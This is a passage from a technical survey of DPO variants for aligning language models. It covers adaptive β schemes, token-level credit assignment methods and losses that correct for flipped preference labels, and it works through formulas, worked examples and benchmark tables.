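The formula suggests why. M₀ follows the average margin of whatever data the model is training on, so β stays close to β₀ on average, even if every pair has a high gap. Random batches also contain similar mixtures of high-gap and low-gap pairs. Suppose that high-gap pairs have an average margin of 4, low-gap pairs have an average margin of 0, and their shares are those in the last row. Random variation in the number of high-gap pairs then typically moves the mean margin of a 64-pair batch by about 0.25, which changes β by about 15%. β-DPO therefore can't make up for a β₀ that is five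 times too small for the dataset.

### Are low-gap pairs informative or mislabelled?

Wu and colleagues interpret a low margin differently in different parts of their paper. They first treat it as a sign that a pair is informative. But when they compared several filters, the best one removed the 20% of each batch with the largest gradients. These are the pairs with the smallest margins, and the paper suggests that they are especially likely to have flipped labels.

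Both claims can be true because they concern different ranges of the margin. A pair with a margin near zero may be informative, while a pair at −3 may be mislabelled. The β formula doesn't separate these cases, since it keeps lowering β as the margin falls. Anthropic HH is also less clean than "low gap" suggests, given the estimates above that 25% to 39% of its labels are wrong.

The margin also measures what the policy has learnt so far, which need not match the quality of the pair. *KL Penalty Control* gives two examples from a DPO-trained model. In the first, a user asks about the singer Bessie Smith. The chosen response offers little more than links, while the rejected one gives a long biography, so the label may be wrong, yet the reported margin is 88. In the second, a user asks how to bake baguettes. The chosen response at least gives instructions, while the rejected one recommends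 a guide without providing it, yet the margin is −43. β-DPO's formula would raise β for the first pair and lower it for the second, which is the opposite of what it should do given their quality. The paper picked these extreme cases from a large dataset, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

β also scales the size of each step, so lowering it doesn't necessarily make updates larger. A smaller β weakens the gradient separating the two responses unless the margin is already above about 1.28. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) accordingly treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences.

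A small β lets the model drift further from the reference model, but only over many steps. β-DPO uses each β for a single step and then switches to another value close to β₀ for the next batch, so changing β mostly affects the step size. If these changes do protect against wrong labels, it may be because a lower β weakens the updates from suspect batches, which is the opposite of what lowering β is meant to do.

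### ε-DPO: a small test for every pair

ε-DPO estimates how well the policy would separate the two responses if β were slightly different. (Here ε is the size of that change, not the flip rate.) The measure of separation is

z = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x).

If z would rise with a smaller β and fall with a larger one, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). If z would fall with a smaller β and rise with a larger one, the pair gets β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. This is always the case at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are identical. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two adjusted values are 0.099 and 0.101.

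Training a new model for each β would be far too expensive, so ε-DPO estimates the neighbouring policies from the two models it already has. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy at β/λ is proportional to

π(y|x)^λ · π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ),

where π is the best policy at β. A λ above 1 exaggerates the difference between the policy and the reference model, and a λ below 1 reduces it. ε-DPO applies this token by token. It takes λ times the policy's raw scores for the next token plus 1 − λ times the reference model's, and converts the result into probabilities. DPO needs both models' scores for its loss anyway, so the test requires no extra passes through either model.

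A short calculation shows what the test measures. For small ε, replacing β with β/(1 + ε) changes z by about

ε · [gap − (K(y_w) − K(y_l))],

where K(y) adds up the reverse KL between the two models' next-token distributions along the response y. If the K terms are equal, the test reduces to the sign of the margin. Pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled, relative to the reference model, get a smaller β, and the others get a larger one.

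The pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has a gap of 5. If K is 4 for the chosen response and 3 for the rejected one, the bracket equals 4 and β falls to 0.099. K is a sum over tokens, so a long rejected response usually has a large K, which makes a smaller β more likely. This may be why the Bessie Smith pair, with its long rejected biography, gets a smaller β.

After each step, the average of the β values in the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. If the pairs' results keep shifting β in the same direction, the changes can therefore accumulate, whereas β-DPO starts every step from β₀.

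The table compares ε-DPO with other methods on the same starting models. SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. TR-DPO keeps β fixed but updates the reference model during training, here by gradually merging the policy's weights into it.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
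|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | – | – | – |
| TR-DPO | 43.5 | 34.7 | – | – |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 17.2 |

ε-DPO beats DPO in all four columns, by 0.9 to 8.8 points, although SimPO is clearly ahead on Arena-Hard with Mistral. The scores of the other methods come from earlier papers, while the ε-DPO runs had a fresh search over four learning rates and three values of ε. All the runs started from β = 0.01, the best value for DPO in the earlier search, so the gain is not simply a correction of an oversized β.

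A second experiment, on Anthropic HH with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, controlled for more by using the same learning rate for every method and testing four starting values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. It also did better at the same KL than TR-DPO, which moved further from the original model. PairRM, a small reward model, was the only judge, so the evidence for ε-DPO's efficiency is limited to one automatic score.

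### Why ε-DPO works where per-pair β-DPO failed

According to *KL Penalty Control*, per-pair β-DPO fails because it relies on the implicit reward margin, a poor measure of quality, and gives too little weight to confusing pairs.

The first reason explains less than it seems to, because setting β per pair also did poorly when M came from a separate reward model. Wu and colleagues tested their formula with two such models, using SimPO as the base method on Llama-3-8B. With the stronger one, ArmoRM, the length-controlled win rate was 53.7% at a fixed β, 54.9% with β set per batch and 49.1% with β set per pair. Moreover, the test in ε-DPO also depends largely on the implicit margin.

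The second reason has more support. The next table applies β-DPO's per-pair formula with β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1. The push, β · σ(−β · gap), is how strongly an update separates the two responses.

| Margin at β₀ | Push in DPO | β under the per-pair formula | Push under the per-pair formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.088 | −0.08 | −0.013 |
| −1 | 0.073 | −0.02 | −0.009 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
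| 1 | 0.027 | 0.10 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.0003 |

DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong. The per-pair formula reverses the update on those pairs, or almost ignores them if β has a small positive floor. This could help with flipped labels, but correctly labelled pairs that the model has not yet learnt have low margins too. Without a floor, the reversal reinforces itself, since it lowers the margin and makes β even more negative. Wu and colleagues observed that per-pair control spread the margins more widely, which they attribute to extreme values of β.

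This could also explain the collapse in the mixture test. Suppose again that the average margin is 4 for high-gap pairs and 0 for low-gap pairs. M₀ is then 0.4 when 10% of the data is high-gap and 1.6 when 40% is. The margin below which β turns negative rises from about −1.3 to −0.1, so at 40% nearly half of the low-gap pairs fall below it. The per-pair formula would then reverse or ignore much of the useful data at 40%, the mixture where it performed worst.

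ε-DPO avoids this because β always stays positive and no pair's β differs from the shared value by more than about 1%. For the margins in the table, its push would stay within 2% of DPO's. But such small differences between pairs can hardly account for a six-point gain on AlpacaEval 2. The slow movement of the shared β is a more likely cause. If 40% of the pairs in each batch call for a smaller β and 20% for a larger one, β falls by about 0.2% per step. After 500 steps, roughly one pass over UltraFeedback, it is down to 38% of its initial value. *KL Penalty Control* also found that a larger ε made both KL and the win rate rise faster.

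On this reading, ε-DPO works mainly by adjusting a shared β automatically, with the individual pairs determining whether it rises or falls. Its results don't show that strong per-pair control works. Researchers could test this by letting the pairs move the shared β as before but training them all with the same value, or by capping β-DPO's per-pair changes at 1%. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

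A drawback of changing β during training is that its final value no longer describes the whole run. *The Viscosity of Logic* compared two training paths that ended at the same β and found measurably different models. Rules for changing β may also fail to transfer between tasks. *DynamicPO* (2026) applied β-DPO's rule to a recommendation system and got worse results.

Another option is to adjust β to keep drift near a target. In *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, Chai (2026) raises a base β when a moving average of KL exceeds a target and lowers β when the average falls below the target. When the average is twice the target, β grows by 1% per step. The method limits the base β to between 0.05 and 2. A second rule temporarily raises β for batches on which the model is uncertain.

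GPT-4o-mini preferred this method's answers to those of β-DPO and ε-DPO about 91% of the time, but Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred them only 64% of the time. The runs used about 300 preference pairs, 120 steps and batches of four. Batches that small make β-DPO's averages very noisy, and 120 steps give ε-DPO little time to change β, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the three methods would rank in a full-sized run.

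## What does T-REG change at the level of single tokens?

A preference label covers a whole response. If a 300-token answer loses because of one wrong number, DPO pushes down the probability of all 300 tokens. Credit assignment is the task of working out which tokens made a response better or worse. Token-Level Reward Regularization (T-REG), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the model rate every token in the training pairs and uses the ratings to adjust DPO's updates.

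### How one judgement spreads over many tokens

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log-ratio of y = Σ_t [log π(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)].

β times each term is that token's implicit reward. A chosen response with a log-ratio of +2 might have 20 tokens at +0.1 each, or one token at +4 and others that add up to −2. The DPO loss is the same in both cases. DPO also pushes every token of the chosen response up with the same strength, β · σ(−margin), and every token of the rejected response down with that strength. The pushes cancel only where the two responses share an opening.

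Differences between tokens still emerge over many pairs, because wording that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses gets pushed both ways. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, gave this a theoretical basis. They treat each token as a separate action with its own reward r_t and show that, under the best policy,

β · (log-ratio of token t) = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t.

V_t is the value of the text before the token, roughly the reward still to come if the model continues as well as it can, and V_{t+1} is the value after the token. Summed over a whole response, the V terms cancel except for the starting value. Both responses share that value, so it drops out when they are compared, and the token-by-token derivation gives the ordinary DPO loss.

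The V terms make it harder to say what a token's "true" reward is. Suppose the right answer to a question is "one dog" and the model is rewarded only when the answer is complete. If "dog" is almost certain to follow "one", the value rises as soon as the model writes "one", so that token gets most of the credit. Preference labels can't be used to distinguish this from a reward given for "one" itself, because only the total reward affects the comparison. Many assignments of credit fit the same labels equally well, so any method for choosing one needs information beyond the labels.

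DPO seems to assign token rewards coarsely in practice. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots DPO's token rewards for one pair of responses. The rewards were nearly uniform, although DPO gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens, including the number "13". *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work in which implicit rewards gave too much weight to punctuation and line breaks.

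### How T-REG rates a token

T-REG gets its extra information from the reference model, using two prompts. The first contains a question, an answer and an instruction to rewrite the answer so that it closely resembles the original but is better in helpfulness, correctness, coherence or verbosity. The second calls for a worse rewrite. The software feeds in the original answer as if it were the rewrite and records the probability of each token under both prompts. This takes two passes through the model per response, and the model never generates a rewrite.

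The token's reward is

r̂_t = σ(log(p_better / p_worse)) − 0.5,

which equals p_better / (p_better + p_worse) − 0.5. For a token with a probability of 0.30 under the "better" prompt and 0.10 under the "worse" one, the ratio is 3 and the reward is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 would give the same result, because only the ratio counts. The reward always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Most rewards are probably close to zero, since both prompts contain the answer and ask for something similar, so the model can largely copy it. For instance, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 give a reward of only 0.01.

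T-REG then adds a term for each response,

L_reg(y) = −β · Σ_t r̂_t · log π(y_t|x, y_<t),

and the full loss for a pair is

−log σ(margin) + α · w · [L_reg(y_w) + L_reg(y_l)].

Here w is σ(−margin), the weight that DPO's gradient already gives the pair, and training treats it as a constant. This weight makes the new term shrink along with the DPO term as the model learns the pair. Zhou and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for α.

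Adding the two gradients shows that T-REG makes only a small change to DPO. It pushes a token in the chosen response up with strength β · w · (1 + α · r̂_t) and a token in the rejected response down with strength β · w · (1 − α · r̂_t). The table gives these strengths relative to plain DPO for α = 0.5.

| Probability, "better" prompt | Probability, "worse" prompt | Token reward | Upward push if chosen | Downward push if rejected |
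|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.30 | 0.85 | 1.15 |

Even at the largest α, no token's push changes by more than 25%, and none changes direction. A good phrase in a rejected response still becomes less likely, but slightly more slowly. Zhou and colleagues say their term raises the likelihood of well-rated tokens and lowers that of poorly rated ones. This is true of the term alone, but in the combined loss the preference label always determines whether a token is pushed up or down.

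### What T-REG gains

Zhou and colleagues added the term to both DPO and SimPO, using the same UltraFeedback pairs as in their comparison with TDPO.

| Model and measure | DPO | DPO with T-REG | SimPO | SimPO with T-REG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 47.0 | 50.8 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 46.0 | 51.1 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 35.9 | 40.3 | 33.1 | 34.4 |
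| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 68.9 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 66.9 | 66.4 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard | 58.6 | 60.2 | 63.0 | 64.2 |

Adding T-REG to DPO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate and Arena-Hard score by about four points each. Gemma gained less than two points, and its raw win rate fell slightly. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised both models' length-controlled win rates more than adding T-REG did.

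T-REG was not always the best token-level method. Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) first trains a DPO model, then runs PPO with that model's token log-ratios as rewards. With Gemma, it scored 63.1 on Arena-Hard, almost three points above DPO with T-REG, but it did worse with Llama. T-REG is simpler, because RTO brings back the reinforcement learning that DPO was meant to avoid. Selective Preference Optimization (SePO), which trains only on the tokens with the most extreme rewards, roughly matched DPO on Llama but produced degenerate text on Gemma.

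### Which part of T-REG matters

The ablations, all on Llama-3-8B, replace one part of the method at a time.

| Variant | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 47.0 | 46.0 | 35.9 |
| T-REG | 50.8 | 51.1 | 40.3 |
| Without the pair weight w | 48.0 | 46.3 | 35.1 |
| Token rewards from a DPO model | 49.8 | 51.0 | 36.9 |
| Likelihood term on the chosen response | 46.0 | 43.4 | 32.7 |

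Removing the pair weight w from the token-reward term eliminated most of the gain. The upward push on a chosen token is then β · (w + α · r̂_t), and w shrinks as the margin grows while α · r̂_t stays the same. At a margin of 2, w is 0.12. With α = 0.5, a token reward of −0.3, computed from the model's own ratings, contributes −0.15. The sum is negative, so training makes the token less likely even though it belongs to the chosen response.

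Taking the rewards from a trained DPO model instead of the two prompts kept most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, but only one of the 4.4 points gained on Arena-Hard. The prompts seem to add something on harder questions. Zhou and colleagues don't report a stricter test, which would be to shuffle the rewards among the tokens of each response. If the shuffled version did as well, the gain would have nothing to do with credit assignment.

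They attribute the poor result of the plain likelihood term to the low-quality tokens that it also reinforces. But the two terms differ greatly in strength. At the start of training with β = 0.1, T-REG changes the push on a chosen token by at most 0.0125, whereas a likelihood term with α = 0.1 adds 0.1. The ablation therefore compares a gentle adjustment with a strong one as well as selected tokens with all tokens. (The printed formula for this variant also has the wrong sign and would make the chosen response less likely. This is presumably a misprint.)

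### Whether the token ratings are right

The direct evidence that T-REG improves credit assignment consists of three examples. In one, the user wanted only the first letter of "Test" capitalised, but the response was entirely in capitals. DPO gave the mistake a positive implicit reward, while T-REG gave it a negative one. In the other two, T-REG penalised a wrong answer where the right one was "one dog", and rewarded a correct "4" that DPO did not. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of a quantitative check as a limitation and know of no benchmark for one.

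The T-REG experiments did not use corrupted labels, so their results bear on credit assignment more than on noise. The formula suggests some protection against noise, because the token rewards don't depend on the label. Flipping a pair makes the better response the rejected one, but its good tokens still have positive rewards, so T-REG pushes them down less than DPO would. The protection is slight. In the example with a reward of 0.25, it removes an eighth of the wrong push, while at a margin of 2 a flipped pair has seven times the weight of a correct one.

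### TGDPO: a different β for every token

TGDPO, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes the token rewards in the margin. It first trains an ordinary DPO model and uses β times that model's token log-ratios as the rewards r̂_t. A second training run starts from the original model and multiplies β by 1 + α · r̂_t for each token in the chosen response and by 1 − α · r̂_t for each token in the rejected one. The same factors appear in T-REG's gradient, but in TGDPO they also change the margin and therefore the pair's weight.

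The derivation has a gap. When β differs at every token, the normalising constants no longer cancel between the two responses. Zhu and colleagues drop them because σ is an increasing function, so adding a constant inside it doesn't change which policy is best. This works for a single pair whose label is certain, but in a dataset the constants would change the relative weight of each pair, so dropping them changes the optimum. Zhao and colleagues, whose method makes the same simplification, call it an approximation.

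TGDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four main set-ups, by 1.7 to 6.2 points. Its most striking result was its stability when Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B until the loss stopped falling. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7% and SimPO's from 39.8% to 4.6%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. The comparison may not be even, because DPO's standard setting was β = 0.01 and TGDPO's was 0.1. If the runs kept these values, DPO had to widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses ten times as far to reach the same loss.

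It is also unclear what produces the gain. In this experiment, the earlier model's β was 0.01 and α was 0.5, so a token with a log-ratio of 1 has a reward of 0.01, which changes its β by half a percent. Yet TGDPO scored 43.9%, against 34.8% for DPO with the same β of 0.1. Such small differences between tokens can hardly explain a nine-point gain, so the code may scale the rewards differently from the formula.

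Zhu and colleagues report that rewards from a much weaker DPO model worked almost as well (42.8% against 43.9%), and they call TGDPO robust to the quality of its rewards. The result could equally mean that the details of the rewards matter little. The source of the rewards did seem to matter for a model without earlier preference training, where the win rate was 12.8% with rewards from a DPO model and 26.9% with rewards from a SimPO model. However, those two runs also used different values of β and α.

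### Do token ratings go stale?

T-REG and TGDPO both fix their token rewards before training. Zhao and colleagues argue that such rewards lose their relevance as the model changes. In a test run of their method, Se-DPO, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were still in the top fifth at the end.

After a warm-up with plain DPO, Se-DPO recomputes each token's credit at every training step. A small network computes the credit from the size of the token's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution. High entropy means the reference model was unsure, which makes the log-ratio at that position noisier. The method rescales the credits to average 1 within each response, then multiplies the token rewards by them. The table includes a version with fixed credits. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rates are raw, meaning they are not adjusted for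 response length.

| Llama-3-8B, by source of the labels | DPO | Fixed credits | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, AlpacaEval 2 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 43.9 | 47.2 |
| PairRM, Arena-Hard | 30.4 | 31.2 | 34.3 | 42.6 |
| PairRM, MT-Bench | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 |
| ArmoRM, Arena-Hard | 36.2 | 38.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| ArmoRM, MT-Bench | 8.2 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

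Fixed credits barely improved on DPO, while updated credits added as many as 12 points. But Se-DPO's MT-Bench score with ArmoRM labels fell a full point below that of the untrained model, so the win rates overstate the improvement. The win rates also aren't corrected for length, so longer answers could account for part of the improvement. On two smaller models, Se-DPO and TGDPO each won two of the four comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The experiments don't include T-REG, whose ratings come from prompts and may become outdated differently from log-ratios.

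### TLRS-DPO: penalising tokens that rise in rejected responses

Two other token-level methods do come with tests on flipped labels. *TLRS-DPO* adds a penalty that applies only to the rejected response. A token's risk is its log-ratio if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a risky token is one that has become more likely although it belongs to a rejected response. (A smooth version of this rule is also possible.) The method sets a threshold at

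median risk + κ · (median distance from the median risk)

and penalises the average risk of the tokens at or above it. The penalty grows during training, with its weight rising from 0.1 to 0.5.

For example, log-ratios of −0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 give risks of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. The median risk is 0.2 and the median distance from it is 0.1. With κ = 3 the threshold is 0.5, and only the last token meets it. However, DPO usually makes rejected responses less likely. Once more than half of the tokens in a response have become less likely, the median and the threshold are both zero, so every token meets the threshold and the method no longer singles out outliers.

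The table gives scores with clean labels and the reported drop on AlpacaEval 2 after flipping 20% of the labels. TIS-DPO, another token-weighting method, estimates its weights with additional models.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Fall with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.7 | 51.2 | 8.7% |
| TIS-DPO | 67.4 | 59.9 | 5.4% |
| T-REG | 68.2 | 61.3 | 4.1% |
| TLRS-DPO | 70.6 | 64.1 | 2.9% |

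With noisy labels, scores fell less for all three token-level methods than for DPO, and T-REG's fell less than half as much as DPO's. This supplies the missing noise test for T-REG, and the result is better than its small adjustments would suggest. But T-REG's lead over DPO on clean labels is surprisingly large, at 9.5 points on the length-controlled measure, compared with 3.8 and 1.4 in the original T-REG experiments. An undertuned DPO baseline could explain both this lead and DPO's large fall.

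The explanation for TLRS-DPO's robustness is also doubtful. *TLRS-DPO* attributes it to updates that concentrate on high-risk tokens, but the ordinary DPO loss still trains on every token of every pair. In a flipped pair, the rejected response is the better one, so if the model has rightly learned to favor some of its tokens, the penalty pushes them back down and adds to the damage. Any benefit more likely comes from the general restraint on tokens that have risen far above their reference probability.

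The ablations are of little help because they use a "representative subset" of the math test GSM8K on which DPO solves 72.4% of problems, compared with 58.3% on the full test.

### PORT: weights from probability ranks

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, start from the error that flipped labels introduce into the gradient. Minimising an upper bound on this error gives an ideal token weight that shrinks exponentially with the pair's chance of being flipped times the size of the token's gradient. The first is unknown and the second is expensive to compute, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the token probabilities in a batch and compares the token at position t in the chosen response with the one at the same position in the rejected response:

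weight_t = γ · exp(−ρ · (rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token)),

with ranks from 0 to 1, ρ = 0.3 and γ = 1.5. If the chosen token is at the 20th percentile and the rejected one at the 80th, the weight is 1.25. The reverse case gives 1.80. PORT thus trusts a pair less when the model finds the rejected response likelier, whereas DPO's own weight grows when the model disagrees with a label.

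The substitute correlates only roughly with the quantity it stands for. The correlation was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Tokens at the same position in the two responses are also mostly unrelated once the responses diverge.

In the main noise test, Zhu and colleagues flipped labels in the harmlessness part of Anthropic HH. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. Among the baselines, Dr.DPO weights whole pairs and SamS selects which pairs to train on.

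| Flip rate | DPO | β-DPO | Dr.DPO | SamS | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.3 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 56.8 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| 40% | 53.4 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 60.1 | 65.9 |

From the first row to the last, PORT's win rate fell by 2.6 points and DPO's by 5.9. PORT also led when label flips were more common among near-ties, with 62.5% against 58.5% for Dr.DPO. On AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with simulated human feedback, PORT scored 67.6% and SamS 64.8% when 30% of labels were flipped and the model was Llama-2-7B. The two methods were level when the model was Qwen3-4B.

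The Anthropic HH results come from only 100 test prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about five points. A separate classifier judged whether the answers to the same prompts were safe, and PORT led there too. At the highest flip rate, 53% of its answers were safe, compared with 38% of DPO's. But the classifier can pass irrelevant answers, such as a long ramble about Mother's Day in response to a question about pushing a sister into a river. The two measures also agree suspiciously well for different judges. In the tests with uniformly random flips, any two methods with the same safety rate have win rates within 0.1 points of each other.

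PORT's advantage may also have little to do with its token weights. With the chosen settings, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so no token counts for less than it does in DPO. Setting γ to 1.5 has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.15, while the DPO-based baselines all ran at 0.1. In a search over settings, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled the gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities on held-out pairs, and changing ρ had a much smaller effect. Training with ρ = 0 and γ = 1.5 would show how much the token weights contribute, but the search covered only ρ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

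## Can the loss itself correct for wrong labels?

T-REG, TLRS-DPO and PORT limit the damage from flipped labels by adjusting individual tokens. Other methods change the loss for the whole pair. Conservative DPO and robust DPO assume a flip rate ε and apply the same correction to every pair. Dr. DPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO give less weight to pairs whose label conflicts with the policy's implicit rewards, and don't need ε. DPO-PRO allows for errors in an estimated preference probability.

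In the formulas below, m is the margin and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) is the DPO loss. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its margin, and

ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m.

At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127 with the labels as given and 2.127 with the labels swapped.

### Two corrections for a known flip rate

Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO in a note from 2023. It weights the two losses by the chance that each labelling is right:

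(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale the result. Their robust DPO loss is

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1 and a margin of 2, the conservative loss is 0.9 × 0.127 + 0.1 × 2.127 = 0.327. The robust loss is (0.9 × 0.127 − 0.1 × 2.127) / 0.8 = −0.123.

Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the conservative loss equals ℓ(m) + εm, which adds a penalty for a larger margin. It is lowest where σ(−m) = ε, which for ε = 0.1 is a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. Beyond that point, gradient descent reduces the margin, much as in IPO. The robust loss equals ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε), which adds a reward for a larger margin instead. For ε = 0.1, this loss falls without limit as the margin grows, by at least 0.125 per unit.

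A bonus for larger margins looks like a strange remedy for noise, but it makes the loss correct on average. Suppose the correct labels would give a pair the margin m. With probability 1 − ε the dataset contains those labels, and with probability ε it contains the swapped ones, which turn m into −m. The average robust loss, multiplied by 1 − 2ε, is then

(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] + ε · [(1 − ε) · ℓ(−m) − ε · ℓ(m)].

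The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²] · ℓ(m) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(m). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ(m), the DPO loss on the correct labels. In the example, the robust loss is −0.123 for a correctly labeled pair and 2.377 for the same pair with its label flipped. The average is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, compared with 0.487 for the conservative loss.

The same thing happens to the gradient. Plain DPO weights each pair by σ(−m). Conservative DPO subtracts ε from this weight, and robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the weights when correct pairs have a margin of 2 and 10% of the labels are wrong. The last column averages the weights over the dataset, counting those of flipped pairs as negative.

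| Loss | Weight, correct pair | Weight, flipped pair | Average push in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all labels correct | 0.119 | – | 0.119 |
| DPO | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.019 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.019 | 0.781 | −0.061 |
| Robust DPO | 0.244 | 1.006 | 0.119 |

Robust DPO restores the push that clean labels would give. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes each flipped pair push harder in the wrong direction, but the correct pairs add more push in total because there are nine times as many of them.

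Conservative DPO makes the shortfall worse. If the model can't tell which pairs are flipped, the noise alone stops plain DPO at a margin of 2.2. Conservative DPO allows for the same noise a second time and stops at 1.5. If the model memorises individual pairs, however, conservative DPO still holds each margin at 2.2, whether the label is right or wrong. It therefore helps more with stability than with robustness. Robust DPO, by contrast, removes the average effect of the noise but strengthens the pressure to drift.

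### Robust DPO's guarantee and its price

Chowdhury and colleagues' main guarantee covers log-linear policies, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. If the reference model's responses cover those features well, the average reward of the trained policy falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε),

with high probability, where d is the number of weights and n the number of pairs. A flip rate of 10% multiplies the bound by 1.25, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by 5. To get back to the bound for clean labels, a developer would need 1.6 times as many pairs in the first case and 25 times as many in the second.

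The robust loss needs extra data because correcting for wrong labels increases its variance. At a margin of 2, the robust loss of a pair has a standard deviation of 0.75 when 10% of labels are wrong and 4.9 when 40% are. The correction is right on average, but the loss on a small dataset may be far from that average. For neural networks, the bound on the estimation error also contains a term that does not shrink with more data. The proof assumes that the policy's parameters stay within fixed limits, so it does not cover the endless growth of margins that the loss encourages.

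The guarantee also requires knowing the true flip rate. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response and 10% of the labels flip at random, so that 74% of the recorded labels favor that response. If q is the recorded share and ε is the assumed flip rate, robust DPO trains the policy as if the true share were (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the effect of assuming different values of ε.

| Assumed ε | Inferred share | Best margin |
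|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 74% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 80% | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 0.26 or more | 100% or more | infinite |

Setting ε below the true noise rate leaves some of the noise uncorrected. An estimate that is too high is more dangerous, because the loss then treats real disagreement as labelling errors and exaggerates the preference. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *ROPO* that robust DPO tolerates noise only when ε matches the true rate exactly. They add that conservative DPO does so only at ε = 0.5, where its loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so the model learns nothing.

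In practice, ε is another setting to tune. On Anthropic HH, Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best held-out accuracy with 0.1, although other estimates of that dataset's noise range from 25% to 39%. The held-out labels also contain errors, so tuning ε on them can't establish the true noise rate.

Their main experiment used film reviews. GPT-2 Large generated four continuations for each opening, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 of these pairs.

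| Average reward | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels, and conservative DPO ended below plain DPO, as expected from the calculation above. In an RLHF pipeline, applying the same correction to the reward model's loss raised PPO's reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

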